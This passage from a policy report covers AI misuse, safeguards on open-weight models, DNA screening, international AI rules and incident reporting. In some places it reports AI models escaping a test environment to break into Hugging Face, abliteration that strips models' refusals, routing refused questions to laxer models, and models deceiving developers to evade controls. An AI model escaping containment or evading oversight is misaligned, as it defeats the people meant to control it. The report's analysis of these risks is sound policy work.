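These cases prove that criminals use commercial models and that providers catch some of them. They can't show how common such misuse is, because the companies chose which cases to publish and couldn't include criminals they hadn't detected. Anthropic acknowledges that its examples "aren't typical misuse".

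The totals have a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but people can lose an account for many reasons, including using Claude from an unsupported country. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, which found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. That figure covers only the attackers Anthropic caught, and an attacker who asks for malware is probably easier to catch than one who asks for help with ordinary code.

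Financial harm is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but most of the evidence was what the scammers had typed, which OpenAI could not verify. The same report shows that a refusal doesn't necessarily prevent harm. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

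### Giving trusted customers more

Under *tiered access*, a company offers its AI models' most dangerous abilities only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model discussed earlier. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. According to Anthropic's misuse report, Fable 5 also restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons.

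The best evidence for such limits comes from the case of a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but the finding is plausible because those models could not do expert-level biology.

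In another biology case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can tell good intent from bad in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is through programmes for trusted users.

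Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August. Vetting customers doesn't help if criminals steal a trusted organisation's access key.

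### When anyone can download the model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model to their own machines, its developer can't read the requests, close the account or withdraw the model. In Mali, for example, a consultant used Anthropic's Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

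The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 19 H100 chips. Most criminals would have to rent those chips or use a company that hosts the model, and either business could check its customers. Smaller open models need much less hardware, so criminals can run them without going through these checks.

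British and American government testers examined its predecessor, Kimi K3, before Moonshot released the weights. NIST reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, more than any earlier open-weight model. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

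K3 also completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, so the result points to a risk for badly protected companies rather than well-protected ones.

### What Moonshot removed, and what remained

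AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training text and practice tasks, then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

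| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and would have risen by 57.2 without them, so about five-sixths of the increase remained. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

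Removing training material may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised knowledge. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AISI found that a model trained without such material was much more resistant to later attempts to teach it the material than models with ordinary safeguards were. But it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question.

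Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing open weights that would extend "the absolute limit" of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. By its own figures, Moonshot met this aim. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, while the version without the cuts would have scored above it. However, a limit defined by the best existing open model rises whenever any developer releases a stronger one, so the least cautious company would set the standard for everyone else.

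### For and against open release

Defenders benefit from open models too. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations test their own software. An organisation can do this without sending confidential code to another company, and no foreign government or provider can cut off its access. Security teams also avoid the risk of a commercial model refusing a legitimate request because it resembles an attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to break into it.

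Supporters also argue that if DeepSeek's model is already available and scores higher, withholding K3.1 Pro wouldn't deprive attackers of much. This is a strong argument about a single release, but much weaker as a rule for all releases, because each one makes the next look harmless. Attackers also need only one weakness, and many of the organisations they target are slow to fix them.

The strongest reason for limits on releasing model weights is that a release can't be undone. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can restrict it the same day. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Using a gap like that for independent tests would add little burden, and 12 days might be enough for a basic cyber test. But a bad result would have to be grounds for stopping the release, and no international agreement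 provides for that.

InternetUA reports that in October China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. A general-purpose model that can write code could do both, so regulators would have to decide whether publishing its weights counts as exporting such technology.

### Checking DNA orders

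A check at the point of harm, which in fraud is often the bank, works whichever AI model the criminal used. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments.

For biological weapons, one such point is the purchase of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it as a sequence of letters, and a supplier manufactures the molecule. A careful supplier screens the order as follows:

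1. Staff confirm who the customer is and whether the institution is real.
2. Software compares the sequence with known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If it finds a match, a biologist judges whether the sequence is actually dangerous.
4. For a dangerous sequence, staff ask about its purpose and the laboratory's permits.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record and may alert the authorities.

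The software typically compares short stretches of DNA. The 2024 American framework planned to reduce their length from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 can take 4⁵⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, and an exact match will almost never happen by chance. Most false alarms occur because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so a biologist has to look at the matches.

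Several standards exist, but most don't bind every supplier.

| Standard | Who must follow it |
|---|---|
| ISO 20688-2 (2024), an international standard for making synthetic genes that includes screening | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | Its members, which it estimates have about 80% of the world market |
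| US framework (2024) | Buyers with federal funding, who were to use suppliers that screen; a May 2025 order required a replacement within 90 days, and the government missed the deadline |
| UK guidance (2024) | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers in the EU, if it becomes law |

At the end of 2025, none of these three jurisdictions had a law in force that required every supplier to screen its orders. Other laws cover some sequences. For example, American rules restrict who may possess DNA that can produce certain dangerous viruses.

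A determined buyer looks for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen, so the 80% market share of suppliers that do screen measures protection only against someone who picks a supplier at random. If one country doesn't require screening, its suppliers can sell to customers elsewhere, and the strict countries must either inspect imported DNA or trust the seller. Strict suppliers also bear costs that their competitors avoid, so each country has some reason to wait for the others to act first.

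Screening can fail even where suppliers do it. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A mandate therefore has to require regular tests and updates of screening software. It also has to cover desktop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, because there is no outside order to check.

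### Privacy, exclusion and evasion

Monitoring conflicts with privacy. Some businesses pay for *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it also helps people hide what they're doing. One platform that Anthropic investigated used such a service to conceal the work of virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires storing some data and checking the user's institution. But stored conversations can leak, and a government that can demand them may use them against dissidents as well as criminals.

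Stricter checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. If a provider with 100 million users wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would flag 100,000 innocent people. Identity checks are hardest on people without accepted documents, and country bans shut out whole scientific communities. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An appeal to a human reviewer would help people banned by mistake, but not those excluded because of their country.

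Resold accounts make identity checks much less useful, because the person who passed the check isn't the person using the model. The poxvirus application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also accuses people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of sending nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Each account would have sent up to 860 requests a day, which an automated coding assistant might also do. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, but its accusation is detailed and fits Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding that attackers now automate registering and replacing accounts.

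Customers can also move to whichever provider is least strict. The developer of the virologists' platform programmed it to send biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, so Anthropic's refusals only changed which company answered. He also used a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude.

Providers could respond by sharing a list of banned customers, as WhatsApp and OpenAI shared leads about the Cambodian scammers. This would make it harder for banned customers to switch providers, but only among companies that joined. Anyone listed by mistake could lose access to all of those companies at once, so the list would need a quick way to correct errors.

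## Matching AI rules and technical standards across countries

A developer can release a model in a country with looser rules, just as a banned customer can move to a more permissive provider. Governments can narrow the gaps between their rules without passing identical laws by *harmonising* them, or making them similar enough that a developer faces roughly the same demands everywhere.

### Four ways to harmonise

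| Method | Who must agree | What gets checked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical law | Every legislature, or every government that joins a treaty | Whether each developer keeps the common rule | Talks take years, and regulators can read the same words differently |
| A shared technical standard under different laws | Experts and national standards bodies, then each country that gives the standard a legal role | Whether developers test and manage risks in the same way | The standard arrives late or measures the wrong thing |
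| Mutual recognition of tests | Governments that trust each other's testers | Whether the foreign tester is competent and honest | Developers pick the most lenient tester |
| One large market's rules spreading abroad | Nobody abroad, except companies that want to sell there | Companies and products in that market | Companies stay out of the market or sell a different version there |

The EU's AI Act is the main example of identical law across countries, since one text binds all 27 member states. Countries can still apply the same text differently, especially where its terms are vague. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes "systemic risk", the term that triggers its strictest duties for AI models, a flexible but uncertain legal category. The EU limits this problem by having the European Commission alone enforce those duties. If Brazil and Japan copied the text, they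 would have no common enforcer or court to settle what it meant.

Under a shared standard, two countries could use the same test to measure an AI system's hacking ability, even if they disagree about how much is too much. This requires less of governments than agreeing on a limit, because engineers can agree on a test procedure without resolving that political disagreement.

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts tests or certificates issued in another. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries already accept each other's security certificates for IT products, but generally only at the lower levels of scrutiny. Mutual recognition may be harder to achieve for tests of dangerous AI models, which would need a lot of scrutiny.

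Mutual recognition of test results also lets developers shop around. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of wrongly passing any one country's test, and five countries accept each other's results. A developer that quietly tries all five and submits only a pass has a 41% chance of success (1 − 0.9⁵). If every country required its own test, the model would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. However, a safe model that each tester wrongly failed 10% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The 10% error rates are invented, and real testers would probably share many mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two systems. Requiring developers to register each test in advance and disclose every result would remove much of the incentive to shop around.

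The last method needs no agreement between governments. The EU's duties apply to providers wherever they are based, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains. When the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Two days earlier, Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described how its safety work fits the EU's code of practice.

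How far such rules spread depends on what they regulate. A developer usually tests a model once, so a test done to meet European rules also provides information about the model used in the United States and Kenya. But companies can easily label AI-generated pictures for European customers alone. They can also withhold products from a market. In 2024, Meta kept some of its models out of the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

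### The rules in December 2026

The EU has delayed some of its AI rules, but not those for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

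The amendment also added a ban, effective since December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The obvious target is "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, to reduce systemic risks, to secure the models against theft and to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds chemical and biological weapons and is much more detailed.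 Signatories generally agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than US$1 billion in damage, which is far above the US$25 million lost in the fraud against Arup.

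New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, though the government promised at least a year without fines. China has no single AI law. Its main rules for chatbots and image generators date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model.

| Rules | Who is covered | Required tests | Outside evaluation |
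|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation for systemic risks, including attacks on safeguards | The code generally requires it of signatories, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Assessments of catastrophic risk, by methods the company chooses | Companies must disclose how far they used it, but needn't use it |
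| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, with the same compute and revenue limits | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | For the safety duties, systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP that also use leading technology and could seriously affect people | Assessment and reduction of risks throughout the system's life | Not required |
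| China, generative AI rules | Public services of any size | A security assessment before launch for services able to influence public opinion | Officials review the filing |

China's requirements seem to be the broadest, but they mostly address risks other than AI-enabled crime and attacks. Providers follow a national standard that calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could easily pass this test and still be very good at breaking into a hospital network.

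No law in the table is the strictest on every point. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that EU law is unclear on this incident, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. California's law has a much higher compute threshold than the EU Act, but it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

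The requirements also look weaker in practice than on paper. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned that the EU's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, had only about 40 people in its safety unit this autumn.

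In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome. An executive order can't override state laws by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, so Congress is probably less likely to pass a broad override from January.

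### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and offers it in Europe, the United States and South Korea. Training takes about two weeks on 100,000 H100 chips running at the speed assumed for hidden training runs.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text counts as general-purpose if its training used more than around 10²³ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This model used 500 times that, so the company has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

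The model passes the stricter EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of training. Above this level, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 51*). The company must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, according to Pinsent Masons. Companies allocate compute in advance, so this one probably knew before training began, and the two weeks would have started then. If they started on the third day instead, training would finish before the deadline.

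A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the company must base this argument on what the model can do. Unless the exception is accepted, the company has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

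In California, the same model is at half the compute threshold, so none of SB 53's duties for frontier models apply to it. It also falls below the thresholds in New York and South Korea. The company's revenue makes no difference, because the model has to meet the compute test first. In China, the company would need to complete the security assessment if it opened a chatbot to the public.

If the company later improves the model with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁶. California counts the developer's later training along with the original run, so the model now exceeds the state's threshold. The company must publish its risk plan and, when it releases the new version, a summary of its risk assessments.

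| Total training compute | EU systemic-risk duties | California SB 53 | South Korean safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, unless the company proves an exception | No | No |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, unless the company proves an exception | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 could match one that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Only the older model would count as a frontier model in California, although both could do the same damage. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and California has asked its technology department to review the state's definitions every year.

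### How a standard gets legal force

A technical standard begins as a voluntary document. A joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, writes global AI standards. National bodies send experts, comment on drafts and vote. To be published, a standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The process often takes about three years. At the rate above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold in that time, so a standard built around particular models would be out of date before it was published.

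The EU then has a formal way to give a standard legal weight:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that covers part of a law.
2. Their experts draft it, and national members vote.
3. The Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

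The last step is called a *presumption of conformity*. The standard remains optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way. For a small company with few lawyers, this is a strong reason to use the standard.

The EU's standards for high-risk AI systems are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how an AI provider should organise its quality management. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the high-risk rules were postponed partly to give companies time to prepare with the right standards.

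The Commission had proposed to tie the new deadlines to when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). This seems the better choice, because companies that dislike the rules have experts on the drafting committees, and tying the deadlines to the standards would have rewarded them for working slowly.

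By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, which matter most for cyberattacks and weapons. It points companies to the code of practice instead. Signing the code helps a company show how it complies, but only following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of conformity.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It gains legal force when a law refers to it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies that follow the framework a defence against some claims. California's SB 53 has a weaker link to standards. It requires large developers to explain how their risk plans take national and international standards into account, but lets them choose which ones to use. China's standard for generative AI is also nominally voluntary, but a provider that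 ignores it will struggle to get its filing accepted.

One global standard could in principle satisfy all of these systems, and world trade rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. But the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its work with AI, so a certified company could still release a model that helps people break into computers. A standard for testing models' hacking ability or biological knowledge would be far more useful against misuse, but the shared guidance from NAAIMES is still far from being such a standard.

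### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives, about 50 of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also called the Paris Call, which contains three main commitments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

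The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. The framework will focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

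They accept responsibility according to their roles. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders.

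The third commitment concerns shared information, incident reports and early warnings, along with protected channels for whistleblowers.

The developers also acknowledge the danger of *abliteration*, which means editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It works on open-weight models, which the shutdown promise doesn't cover once someone has downloaded them. The Declaration says it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but it doesn't propose a way to do so.

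The list of signatories changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies appear on both lists:

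- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Synthesia

The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The Canadian text also leaves out "verification", which the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that urgently need results. Canada may have published an earlier draft, but of the areas listed, verification would matter most between countries that don't trust each other.

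The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the 2026 Declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Without the two leading AI powers, the Declaration can't become a worldwide rule by itself. China signed the broader declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign (Hallam (2025), *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Companies that refuse the 2026 Declaration still have other duties. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, and both Google and Meta have to follow the AI Act if they offer general-purpose models in Europe.

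CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that countries should set common "red lines" and verify compliance, because companies would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

The text supports this criticism, since it sets no deadline, no limit on models' abilities and no procedure for finding that someone broke a promise. Developers agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities "established or recognized", so they promised very little where the authorities have no such standards. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies including Google, Amazon and OpenAI had already agreed to define the severe risks they expected from their models. In early 2025, MLex reported that responses to such commitments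 were patchy and that overlapping commitments were complicating developers' work.

Voluntary promises sometimes lead to laws. Companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety plans, and California later made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. Two Chinese companies also joined the Seoul commitments, even though their government stayed out of the related plans for a network of safety institutes, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The standard format for test results may be the most valuable part of the Paris text, because a later agreement could use it even if none of the other promises were kept.

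### When safety agreements look like a cartel

Companies that agree on safety rules without government involvement risk breaking competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three car makers agreed to delay a new model, buyers would have fewer choices and probably pay more. An agreement between AI developers to delay a dangerous model would look much the same, even if the developers were sincerely worried about safety.

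Safety isn't a general defence to antitrust claims. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had justified by saying cheap work might be dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Companies can also abuse technical standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of its code. The Court let the rival's antitrust claim go ahead.

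Companies face much less antitrust risk when they ask a government to impose a rule on all of them, because the law protects lobbying, or when they take part in open standards work, where courts normally weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint test method is easier to defend than a joint decision not to sell, because each company still decides for itself whether to sell after seeing the results.

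On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. To win, they will need more evidence than similar speeches, because competitors can hold the same opinion without making a deal. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since defendants who lose private antitrust cases normally pay three times the damages.

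Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions make some sense, because companies can compare test methods or warn each other about an attacker without much legal risk, but a joint promise to pause training would carry far more.

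If the waiver were only a Justice Department promise not to sue, private plaintiffs like these subscribers still could. Protecting companies from private suits would normally require a statute, which would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position is reasonable for sharing tests. If the aim is to limit what companies may build, a public law would be better than a private agreement with an exemption, because legislators would set the limit and newcomers would have some say in it.

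### Common rules or national experiments

Common rules let countries compare evidence about AI models. If every country measures hacking ability differently, none can tell whether a foreign model is getting more dangerous or was only given an easier test. For crime and security, this matters more than the usual argument for common rules, which is that they save companies money. A developer that has to run similar tests for five governments wastes staff time and compute, and small developers suffer most.

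Letting countries try different rules is also valuable, because nobody knows yet which ones work. If the EU, with its lower compute threshold, catches dangerous models that California misses, other governments can learn from that. If they had all agreed on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, they could not make this comparison, and they would all have to agree again to change the number.

According to Uuk, the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September whether to strengthen regulation, partly because doing so would bring economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

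A common rule can settle at the weakest level that everyone will accept. This partly happened in New York. The legislature originally voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, which gave companies a more uniform set of rules. But New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents.

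Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum requirements and leaving each country free to demand more. They could share the test method, the format for results and a short list of model abilities that always require an outside evaluation, while each country decides when to refuse a release. This would work fairly well for models that run on a company's own servers, because France, for example, could keep a chatbot off its market even if Brazil allowed it.

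One country's stricter law would not work for open-weight models. In France, for example, it would mostly stop French companies from openly using a model released elsewhere. If 20 countries refused a release and one permitted it, that one country would in effect have decided for all of them. A common minimum standard for open releases is therefore most needed among the countries with capable developers. The United States and China, which have the most capable ones, did not sign in Paris.

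## Reporting AI incidents and sharing warnings

Tests before release miss some dangers, and the developer, a customer or a victim is often the first to discover them. An incident-reporting system gets that knowledge to people who can act on it. Someone notices an event, judges that it meets the definition of a reportable incident and reports it to an authority before a deadline. The authority keeps sensitive details secret and warns others who face the same danger. Later, investigators work out what went wrong and publish the lessons.

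*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices in designing such a system, including who reports, who receives the reports and whether reporters can stay anonymous. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) favours combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This makes sense because other people may report incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

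### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an *AI hazard*. The framework is not binding and has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

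The EU's AI Act covers *serious incidents*, such as deaths, serious damage to property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters or alters them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
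- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if a model deceived someone, but officials may need the report to find out whether it did.

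| | OECD framework | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, voluntarily | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers must; the public may |
| Near misses | Count as hazards | Mostly not covered | Only some cases of deception |
| Deadline | None | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
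| Recipient | Whichever body a country chooses | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority |

Under the code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Neither deadline helps if nobody at the company recognises the event as an incident.

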